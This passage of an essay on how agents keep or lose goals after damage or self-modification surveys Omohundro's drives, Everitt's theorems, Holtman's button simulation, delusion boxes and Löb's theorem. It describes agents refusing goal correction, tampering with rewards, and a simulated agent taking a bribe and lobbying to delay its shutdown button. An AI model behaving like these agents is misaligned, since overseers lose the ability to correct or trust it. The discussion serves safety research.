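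A reference governor sits between the command and the controller. In *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022), it takes the desired command r and the current state, and passes on a modified command v that avoids violating the constraints. With the new ideal gains, the damaged aircraft's elevator setting is −3x + 2v. From level flight, passing on 1.5 would require a setting of 3. The governor could instead pass on 0.5, which requires a setting of exactly 1, and raise the command as the nose starts to move. It might stop at 0.9 to leave some margin.

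The governor needs a correct model to calculate these values. Until the agent detects the fault, the governor still calculates them for the old body. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) therefore combines a governor with fault detection and a change of controller.

With planned degradation, designers decide in advance what the agent should give up. A quadrotor that loses a rotor cannot control its height, position and heading all at once, so Zhou and colleagues' drone gives up control of its heading and spins. It also plans gentler manoeuvres, because its planner treats the rotor opposite the failed one as useless too, which leaves half the thrust. If each rotor could produce 10 newtons, the 1.15 kg drone would have about 38 newtons available for moving sideways at constant height with four rotors and about 16 with two, before subtracting drag and a safety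 factor.

A fallback can keep a machine safe while abandoning its task, as when a car stops safely at the roadside but doesn't take its passengers to their destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on fallbacks has concentrated on this local kind of safety, and it also checks whether a command leaves the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

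### Who may change the target

Zhou and colleagues approved their drone's new priorities when they wrote the rule, and the detector only determines when the rule applies. Eslami and Yu classify agents by what the agents are allowed to change while running. At the lowest levels, the goal is fixed. At an intermediate level, the agent can choose from goals its designers prepared. At the highest level, it can write new goals, but only within a permitted set the designers fixed before deployment.

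A pilot or operator could also approve each change, but not in 27 milliseconds. A workable division would be for a governor to reduce the command immediately and for a person to decide afterwards whether to replace it. The difference between reducing a command and replacing it shows up in the four senses of stability:

| What happens to the command of 1.5 | Specification unchanged | Refers to the same pitch rate | Ranks outcomes as before | Reaches 1.5 |
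|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governor passes on 0.9 and keeps 1.5 in memory | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Someone replaces 1.5 with 0.9 | no | no | no | no |
| The specification always read "1.5, or 0.9 if the elevator is weak" | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three aircraft fly the same way while the elevator is weak, but they differ after a repair. The governor and the conditional specification both let the command rise back to 1.5, while the replaced command stays at 0.9 until someone changes it again. A temporary reduction can therefore become a permanent change of goal if nobody keeps the original.

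One objection to the last row of the table is that a designer can make any change of goal look like stability by describing it as a condition that was there all along. That description is honest only if the designer wrote down both the condition and the substitute before the fault, which is possible only for damage the designer foresaw. For other damage, a person or the agent has to choose a new target afterwards, and a stability proof is little help with the choice. Eslami and Yu's condition, for example, limits how fast a goal may change but not what it may change into.

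## Whether an agent would choose to keep its goal

When damage makes a target unreachable and nobody has prepared a substitute, the agent may have to choose a new target. An agent that can do this could also swap its goal for an easier one at any other time. Whether it would depends on how it compares a future in which it keeps its goal with one in which it doesn't.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, gives the reasoning, which has five steps:

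1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to do most for its goal.
2. Some of the available actions would change the agent itself, including its goal.
3. The agent judges these actions like any others, by the goal it has now.
4. A new goal would redirect everything the agent does afterwards, and this would usually be worse for the present goal.
5. The agent therefore tends to reject the change.

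An agent that loves books, for example, will refuse an edit that would make it want to burn them. Omohundro also expects such an agent to study itself closely before making any improvement, because a careless edit could change its goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, in which an agent could choose to change its goal. The agent could have an odd goal that is about its own stored goal. It could deter attackers by visibly adding to its goal a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself. Or its goal could take up so much memory that the agent would do better to delete the parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thinks the memory case unlikely, but damage could bring it about. Suppose a robot loses half its memory, can no longer climb stairs, and needs space for a new self-model. It has a reason to delete whatever its goal specifies about upper floors. If it does so and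 someone later repairs its legs, that part of the goal will still be missing.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, and predicts that systems will store redundant copies of their data in several places, with error detection. This protects a goal against memory faults, but it would not help the cart with worn wheels. The cart's engineer stored its goal as 15.9 turns, and every copy would contain that same number.

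Step 4 describes only a tendency. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational choice is biased towards preserving desires even when those desires are random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that similar arguments about self-preservation have a gap, because most agents have several goals and what helps one may not help the whole set. The same gap affects goal preservation, since an agent with two conflicting goals might do better overall by dropping one.

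Philosophers have also challenged step 3. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a means required by a goal it still has. Before the change it hasn't failed to do anything the goal requires, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. They claim only that abandoning the goal would not be irrational, and do not predict that agents will do so.

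A critic in an online discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational at that moment if she doesn't press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up something she needs to get it. The paper's answer is that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have. Another participant suggests that the two sides have different agents in mind. One judges the whole future by the goal it has today, while the other judges each moment by whatever goal it has then and adds up the results. Both have goals, but only the first has a reason to protect its current one. Goal preservation therefore depends on how the agent evaluates the future, which designers could get wrong.

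### Three ways to evaluate a change

Everitt and colleagues made this detail exact. In their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, let u′ and π′ be the ones that the action would install, and let h′ be the history after the step. An agent scores an action by the expected value of one of these quantities:

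- Hedonistic: u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)
- Ignorant: u(h′) + γV(h′, π)
- Realistic: u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)

V repeats the same kind of calculation for the rest of the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that it will follow the new policy.

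Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose it averages a reward of 0.6 per step by playing well, and would average 0.1 if it were indifferent between moves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a steady reward of r is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r.

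| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to the constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent counts every future moment as perfect because its later utility function will rate every moment that way. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so the command appears to make no difference. The realistic agent predicts one more good move followed by a long run of careless ones, which it counts as losses.

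Three theorems generalise the example. For a hedonistic agent, switching at every step to a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal in any environment. For an ignorant agent, self-modification never affects the calculated value, so an optimal agent may damage its own program by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs performs just as well by the original utility function. The third theorem holds because installing a policy that would do worse after some percept would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent would not install it.

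Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a policy that performs badly only in situations that its own actions will never lead to. Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly true by definition that realistic agents perform well. The theorems are useful mainly because they show that a designer must make the agent foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal.

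### What the theorems cover when the body changes

The theorems concern what an agent chooses, so they do not cover accidents such as a broken leg. Everitt and colleagues also leave out changes that the environment or an operator makes to the agent. A realistic agent has good reason to protect its goal from damage, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will succeed.

Relearning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so an agent can follow one policy throughout its life and still act differently as evidence accumulates. Its belief function also takes the whole history, so a robot that infers it has lost a leg is applying the same function to a longer history. An ideal agent's utility function therefore survives relearning, because relearning only lengthens the history. But the agent's original belief must already have allowed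 for the damaged body, which is a demanding requirement for a real robot.

Real robots relearn by overwriting numbers in memory, which can change a goal without anyone deciding to change it. If the frozen reward predictors in Orsula and colleagues' robots drifted, as seems likely, retraining in effect modified the robots' utility functions. The theorems assume that an agent knows which of its actions modify it. A robot that doesn't know how retraining affects its reward predictor is like the ignorant agent, which doesn't account for such side effects. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the theorems' assumption an important next step.

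The assumption that self-modification does not affect percepts is reasonable for a program that edits its code while its body stays the same. It fails for a robot that replaces its own camera or lengthens its own legs, because either change would alter its future percepts.

### A robot that stops testing itself

Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Designers often make an agent try random or uncertain actions so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model. These actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent has a reason to remove the code that produces them.

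After damage, a robot may need those actions to discover that its body has changed. Suppose test movements lower a robot's utility by 0.01 per step but, if it is damaged, let it recover 0.3 per step that it would otherwise lose. With γ = 0.99, the tests reduce its total discounted utility by 1.0. If the robot believes the chance of damage is 1 in 10,000 per step, it expects the tests to recover only 0.29 in total, so it removes them. If it believes the chance is 1 in 1,000, it expects them to recover 2.7 and keeps them.

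A robot with accurate beliefs would be right in both cases. But designers often add exploration because they don't trust the agent's beliefs, and the agent would use those same beliefs to decide whether to remove the exploration. It could restore the tests after noticing damage, but without them it may not notice. Dual control involves the same conflict, except that here the agent can permanently remove the probing.

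An agent that protects itself too carefully can also fail to learn that a dangerous action has become safe. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. One action makes the environment delete the agent's program for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes safe. Similarly, a robot that fell when it put weight on a broken leg might never try the leg again, even after a repair.

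### Agents that plan imperfectly

Perfect planning is the least realistic of the theorem's assumptions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected utility. If such an agent cannot modify itself, its loss stays within ε at every step. If it can, the possible loss at step t grows to

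min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything an agent could ever earn.

The growth comes from discounting. With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can earn is 10. Suppose it considers a new program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing. Discounted to the first step, the lost utility is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10 ≈ 0.0096, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may accept the program. At step 67, it loses all the utility that remained. From the first step to step 67, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps.

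Rare events have the same effect as distant ones. Tětek and colleagues give an example that uses an unlikely percept, which can stand for damage. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking a leg in its first step, and a new program would reduce its future utility by 9 units if that happened. The expected loss is 0.009, which is below 0.01, so a robot with ε = 0.01 may install the program. It will then perform well until the leg breaks, when it will no longer be able to cope with the damage.

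Mistaken beliefs turn out to be less dangerous than imperfect choices. If an agent plans perfectly but its predicted probabilities are wrong by up to ε, its expected loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

and this limit does not grow with time. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it is about 1.65 out of 10. An agent with a slightly wrong self-model can therefore be trusted not to make its goal gradually worse.

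The guarantee is much weaker immediately after serious damage. With γ = 0.9, the limit reaches 10 when ε is about 0.11, and the guarantee is empty beyond that point. A robot with a reversed motor may be almost certain of the wrong outcome every time it moves. All these figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

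### Bribes and harmless edits

Even an agent that plans perfectly and knows everything about its world can give up its goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates such an agent running a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. Holtman added a correction term to the reward function so that the agent has no reason to delay the button press.

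In one simulation, the agent could change the reward for electric cars before the button press. It was indifferent to new values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, because petrol cars would still give more reward, so it would build the same cars. It rejected values of 2 or more. The theorem about realistic agents predicts both results.

Such an edit is harmless only while the factory works as the agent expects. The factory can make ten cars of either kind per step. Suppose unforeseen damage cuts petrol production to six. Under the original rewards, petrol cars earn 12 points per step and electric cars 10, so the agent keeps building petrol cars. If the agent had earlier changed the electric reward to 1.5, electric cars would earn 15 and it would switch. An agent that is indifferent between two goals with its present body may therefore accept a change that affects its behavior once its body changes.

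Holtman then added a cat that offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes the correction term. The agent refused offers of up to four cars and accepted offers of six or more. After accepting, it diverted production into lobbying to delay the button press. The agent still judged the offers by its present reward function, which rewards cars but not the agent's survival. The theorem doesn't apply because here the environment responds when the agent modifies itself.

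A fixed penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function raised the threshold to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that if the penalty is too large, the agent might devote a lot of resources to defences against giant meteorites, and anyone who made even an implausible threat to alter its reward function could extort cars from it. In another imagined universe, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, and no design can prevent this. Holtman concludes that any proof of safety has to place limits on what the universe may contain.

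### Agents that corrupt their own percepts

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its utility function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent reprogramming the chessboard to send a reward of 1 at every step. Because the agent's utility function is the reward it receives, doing so would score highly under its current goal.

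Ring and Orseau model the possibility as a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations. They considered four ideal agents:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its observations | Yes, to produce the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival of observations that count as success | Yes, to produce those observations |
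| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides the environment |

If the reinforcement-learning agent's average honest reward is r, it will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.6, that is about 71%, so the agent does not need to be certain that the box exists.

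Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple version of this setting, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is the survival of its code. It already receives the maximum reward from the box, so it only needs to stay intact enough to keep using it. Such an agent could have a strong reason to relearn its body after damage but no reason to return to its task, so successful recovery is poor evidence that an agent still has its original goal.

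### A flattering self-model

Koos and colleagues' damaged robot came close to using a delusion box when its search found gaits that fooled the distance-measuring software. A robot that can edit its self-model could also adopt a model in which its body is better than it really is.

Everitt and colleagues' definitions cover changes of policy and utility function, but the same distinctions apply to self-models. Suppose the cart knows that its wheels have worn to a radius of 0.08 m. It scores 1 point for stopping at the 10 m mark and loses 0.02 for each turn of its wheels. With an accurate self-model, it makes 19.9 turns and scores 0.60. With an overly optimistic self-model that gives the radius as 0.20 m, it would stop after 8.0 turns, believing it had reached the mark when it had travelled only 4 m.

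| How the cart judges a new self-model | Score with the accurate model | Score with the flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| By what the new model will report (hedonistic) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| By its present model, as if its movements would stay the same (ignorant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| By its present model, allowing for its changed movements (realistic) | 0.60 | −0.16 |

Only the realistic cart rejects the flattering self-model, but it would also reject an accurate one if it started with a wrong one. Suppose its wheels have worn to a radius of 0.08 m, but it still believes the radius is 0.10 m. It would predict that adopting the correct radius would make it turn its wheels 19.9 times and overshoot to 12.5 m. It would expect to score −0.40 with the accurate self-model and 0.68 with the old one, so it would keep the old one.

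An agent should therefore choose the self-model that best predicts the evidence, not the one with the highest expected utility, whichever value function it uses. Bongard and colleagues' robot worked this way, with separate optimisers for self-models and gaits. The optimiser that picked its test movements was similar in purpose to the knowledge-seeking agent.

Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three options for someone who has an end but doesn't intend the means it requires: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means are necessary. Dropping the belief seems the least rational of the three, and it is what a cart does when it shortens its journey by exaggerating the size of its wheels.

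Separating the self-model from the objective removes the agent's incentive to make the model too favourable, but not its incentive to corrupt a sensor. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of the world. A chess robot that maximises a stored count of its wins can increase the count directly, but a robot that values actual wins gains nothing by doing so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems. It gives design principles for each and shows that an agent built on both sets has no incentive for either kind of tampering.

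### A preserved goal may be the wrong one

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist when its designers try to correct a mistake in its goal. Suppose the wheels wear down on the cart that tries to make exactly 15.9 turns, and an engineer offers to replace its goal with "10 m". A realistic cart predicts that it would then make 19.9 turns, four more than its present goal specifies, and refuses. Accurate relearning makes this worse, because the cart can now predict exactly how far the correction would take it from 15.9.

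An agent that is still learning what people want may also stop learning too early. If its design lets new evidence replace its utility function, the agent should prevent the replacement, judging by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues say that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a correct goal of human welfare would not protect people's power to override the agent. The people who can override it are a small part of the population, so a goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives the agent little reason not to manipulate them. The argument applies to settled agents, which treat both their goal and their competence to pursue it as beyond doubt.

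Holtman's correction term is a more practical answer. When people press the button, the agent receives a payment equal to

(value of the future if nobody had pressed it) − (value of the future after the press).

Suppose the future is worth 200 points with petrol cars and 100 with electric ones. The correction adds 100 points at the button press, so the agent has 200 either way and gains nothing by delaying the press. Without the correction, the simulated agent lobbied against the press, and with enough influence it delayed it past the factory's 25-step life. With the correction, the agent built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, however much influence it had. Since this agent also tends to preserve its reward function, it has a reason to protect the correction term.

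Small changes in production can determine whether an agent interferes with its button. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself, with a small effect on production in that step. The agent left the button alone if either action reduced production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button if doing so increased production by 1%. Designers are supposed to make interference reduce production, but whether it does depends on the substrate. If damage or a repair left the button's wiring drawing power from the assembly line, cutting the wire could slightly increase production, and an agent that relearned its factory accurately would discover this.

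Another answer is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. Clark reports that such an agent prefers to defer to people if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational. Clark also notes that a proposal by Thornley avoids the argument by giving an agent incomplete preferences, so it doesn't rank every pair of outcomes.

Damage gives an agent a temporary reason to accept correction. While a damaged cart's self-model is unreliable, its instruments may show that it has reached its target when an outside observer can see that it has stopped 2 m short. Listening to the observer then serves the cart's own goal. This reason weakens as the cart relearns its body. To remain correctable afterwards, the cart would have to stay unsure whether its engineer meant a number of wheel turns or a distance in metres, which it can't find out by studying its wheels.

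## When the learner is part of what has changed

A damaged cart can compare self-models or use information from an observer only if the computer doing this still works. Control theorists assume that it does. In the aircraft examples, the computer that stored the gains, ran the update laws and held the reference model was outside the system under study. On a real aircraft, damage can reach that computer because it shares a power supply and an airframe with everything else.

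Take the aircraft with a = 1, b = 2 and ideal gains, and suppose a fault changes one item in the computer's memory:

| Item that changes | What the aircraft does | What learning does |
|---|---|---|
| The gain kₓ, from −1.5 to 0 | Departs from the commanded pitch rate, then returns to it | Removes the error |
| The coefficient of r in the reference model, from 2 to 3 | Settles at 1.5 times the commanded pitch rate | Removes the error relative to the wrong model |
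| The sign of the learning rate γ | Can run away after a small disturbance | Pushes the gains the wrong way, as with the reversed elevator |

The computer recovers from a corrupted gain because it learns the gains, but it cannot recover from a corrupted reference model because it measures every error against that model. When the reference model is corrupted, the tracking error still goes to zero and the proof still holds, but the aircraft pitches 50% faster than the pilot asked.

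Demski and Garrabrant call agents "dualistic" when theory places them outside their world, with fixed channels for actions and observations. AIXI is their main example. An embedded agent is part of its world, so it has no fixed boundary and is smaller than the world it has to model. The difference matters for any machine that people repair. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI cannot even in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code, because nothing in its model of the world corresponds to its own program.

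### Keeping a goal and building a successor

An embedded agent's future controller is a physical object whose behavior will depend on its code, memory and hardware. The agent can affect all of these now, just as it could affect another robot. This is why Demski and Garrabrant treat keeping a goal and building a successor that shares it as one problem.

Suppose a robot's processor is failing, and the robot copies its software to a spare processor connected to different sensors. Some people would say the robot has survived, and others that it has built a replacement. Either way, the robot has to determine whether the copy will have the same goal, whether that goal will refer to the same things when the copy interprets it through the new sensors, and whether the copy will reason well enough to achieve it.

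An agent usually keeps the same goal without doing anything, but only while its memory and the code that reads it stay intact. Under that condition, its task is arguably much easier than that of a designer, who has to specify a successor from scratch. Damage can alter both the memory and the code. After relearning, the later self will also know the new body better than the present self does, so the present self cannot predict everything the later one will do.

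### A self-model smaller than the self

An embedded agent has to store its self-model inside itself. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, but a robot with a gigabyte of memory cannot in general record every bit of that memory and still have room to plan.

The self-model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A robot that always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do cannot have an accurate self-model of the ordinary kind.

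The truth about such an agent and its world is therefore usually not among the hypotheses the agent can represent. The assumption that it is among them is *realizability*, and much of the theory of Bayesian learning depends on it. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h and, after evidence e, changes it to

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e).

Even without realizability, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the probability the learner initially gave h. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If h starts with a probability of 1/8, the learner's total loss is at most three bits greater than h's, however many predictions the learner makes.

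Other guarantees fail. Suppose a worn wheel slips at random on half its turns, but the robot's model allows only two slip rates, 40% and 60%, which it first considers equally likely. Each slip multiplies the odds of 60% by 1.5, and each clean turn divides them by 1.5. The robot is more than 99% sure of 60% when slips lead by 12, and equally sure of 40% when clean turns lead by 12. If the robot runs forever, both leads keep recurring, so it never settles on one rate, and it is wrong whenever it is confident because the true rate is 50%.

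Demski and Garrabrant add that probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and that estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly wrong. The cart discussed earlier is a small example, since its self-model had no variable for a braking delay and so learned a false braking strength.

Even a correct hypothesis may not help an agent if the agent cannot work out what follows from it in time. For example, a robot might store an exact description of its damaged processor and still not know how long its next plan will take to compute, because it can find out only by computing the plan.

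### When an ideal agent predicts its own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts from its actions but does not model the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a variant, joint AIXI, that treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for rules that generate both. This is the most direct way to make AIXI model itself as part of the world.

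Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the action just taken. In a robot, this would be a motor sensor that always confirms the commanded move. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero.

Joint AIXI's actions change how much weight it gives to each hypothesis about its percepts. This can mislead an agent, as a simpler one with only two hypotheses shows. One hypothesis is that commands are coin flips and the sensor always repeats them. The other is that the command is always 1 and the sensor repeats it 90% of the time. After ten commands of 1 and ten correct readings, the probability of the data is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 under the first hypothesis and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 under the second. Starting from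 even odds, the agent now favours the second by about 357 to 1. It therefore expects about a tenth of its future readings to be wrong, although none has been so far, because the second hypothesis fit its own commands better.

Joint AIXI has far more hypotheses. For any computable pattern of actions, one of them combines that pattern with the right sensor rule, so only an uncomputable action sequence can defeat it. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, but they acknowledge that a deployed agent would pick its own and might never produce a harmful sequence. The failure disappears in every deterministic environment if the agent rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. Whether anything similar works in random environments is an open question.

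None of the hypotheses AIXI considers describes AIXI itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Reflective oracles remove this difficulty. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite, no fixed answer can be right, so the oracle answers at random. The program's output is then random too, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

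An AIXI that can consult such an oracle belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so realizability can hold. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because an ordinary computer could approximate the agent increasingly well over time. But they find it unclear how the ideal agent would treat improvements to itself. The approach deals with self-reference, but the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power, so the problem of the robot's limited memory remains.

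Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead, using its estimate of how it will act afterwards. Its designers also assume realizability, which here means that the policies it considers include an optimal one. In the form that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, its initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, and Bayesian updating keeps them so. This would be a handicap after damage. If a failing battery slows a robot's processor and weakens its motors, the robot should suspect its motors when it notices that it is deciding slowly, but with independent beliefs it would not.

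Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make this kind of connection possible in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. Evidence about either can then change beliefs about the other. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even when the future differs from the past. A broken leg would then be an event in a universe the agent already considered possible. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to satisfy that condition while including all computable universes.

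Coupled beliefs can also distort choices. These agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Meulemans and colleagues value this theory because it lets copies of an agent cooperate. But if damaged robots run self-tests more often than healthy ones, running a test is evidence of damage, and a robot that reasoned crudely in this way might avoid testing itself. A robot that already knows why it is considering the test would learn little about its condition from deciding to run it, so a good enough self-model should remove the problem.

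### Löb's theorem and proof-based trust

Demski and Garrabrant describe *Vingean reflection* as trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. A driver planning a route through a new city does not plan every step, but trusts their later self to work out the rest. Researchers first studied this kind of trust in agents that require proof.

Suppose a robot takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to hand control to a successor that reasons from the same axioms and follows the same rule. Approving the successor looks easy, since everything it does will have a proof behind it. Löb's theorem makes it hard. Write □P for "the system can prove P", where the system contains ordinary arithmetic. The theorem is

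□(□P → P) → □P.

If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a twelve-line derivation that relies on a self-referring sentence ψ, equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". In outline, starting from a proof of □P → P:

1. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → P. The system can also prove □ψ, so it can prove P. This gives □ψ → □P.
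2. Together with □P → P, this gives □ψ → P.
3. That is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
4. It can therefore prove □ψ and, by step 2, P.

Now let S(b) mean "action b is safe". The obstacle follows quickly:

1. The successor takes action b only if it has proved S(b).
2. To approve the successor without knowing which action it will choose, the robot needs to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every available b.
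3. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe.
4. The robot can therefore approve only a successor whose every available action it could have approved itself.

If one of those actions is provably unsafe, a consistent robot cannot prove the statement it needs, even though the successor would never choose that action.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine with an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would permit some action. The machine then knows that the sentence is provable but cannot infer that it is true, so it cannot act until it has obtained the proof and checked every line. The same problem arises without the assistant if the machine proves that a proof exists but the proof is too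 long to write out.

An agent that can reason about itself can get even a simple choice wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more, and takes $10 if it finds none. Consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because logic counts an if-then statement with a false condition as true. The agent can prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence itself. If it searches long enough, it finds this proof and takes the $5. Its goal is intact and it has proved nothing false, but it makes the wrong choice, and searching for longer does not help.

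### Ways round the obstacle

A strong proof system can prove a sufficiently weaker one sound, so the robot could approve a successor with weaker axioms. But each later successor would have to be weaker still, which makes this a poor approach for a robot that expects many repairs.

The machine in Weaver's example could instead accept "this is provable" as permission to act. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) develops a related idea, which Payor notes is not new. The agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. Somebody outside the agent still has to trust the proof system, because the agent never shows that provable sentences are true.

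Weaver shows that accepting provability does not cover every case, because a machine may prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, and then neither permission applies. Weaver therefore adds the notion of *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The machine can infer that a true sentence is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. With this restriction and a weaker logic, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetic axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. A designer could therefore reasonably let a machine act on proofs of assertibility.

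Ahrenbach looks for the cause in the logic of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem follows when an agent can form self-referring sentences, believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes everything its logic proves, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. The standard logics meet these conditions and also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, which produces contradictions for an agent capable of self-reference. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid these contradictions by dropping one of the axioms that cause them.

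Simply trusting one's future self leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a robot has to recalibrate its arm but has no deadline. On Monday, it reasons that it can wait because Tuesday's self shares its goal and will make sure the job gets done. On Tuesday, it reasons the same way about Wednesday. The reasoning looks sound every day, but the robot never recalibrates. A deadline prevents this, because on the last day the robot has no later self to rely on. Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between two problems. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without reason tend to put tasks off forever.

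Löb's theorem still applies when computing power is limited, and although it blocks one kind of trust, it supports another, at least between identical programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. In its example, a program cooperates with another if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, the proof each one needs exists only if the other's search succeeds, which looks circular. The bounded theorem shows that, with a long enough search limit, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate.

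### Trust between successive selves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, replace proof with probability, to which Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way. They divide an agent into moments that each make one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones even when they could remove those properties. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor.

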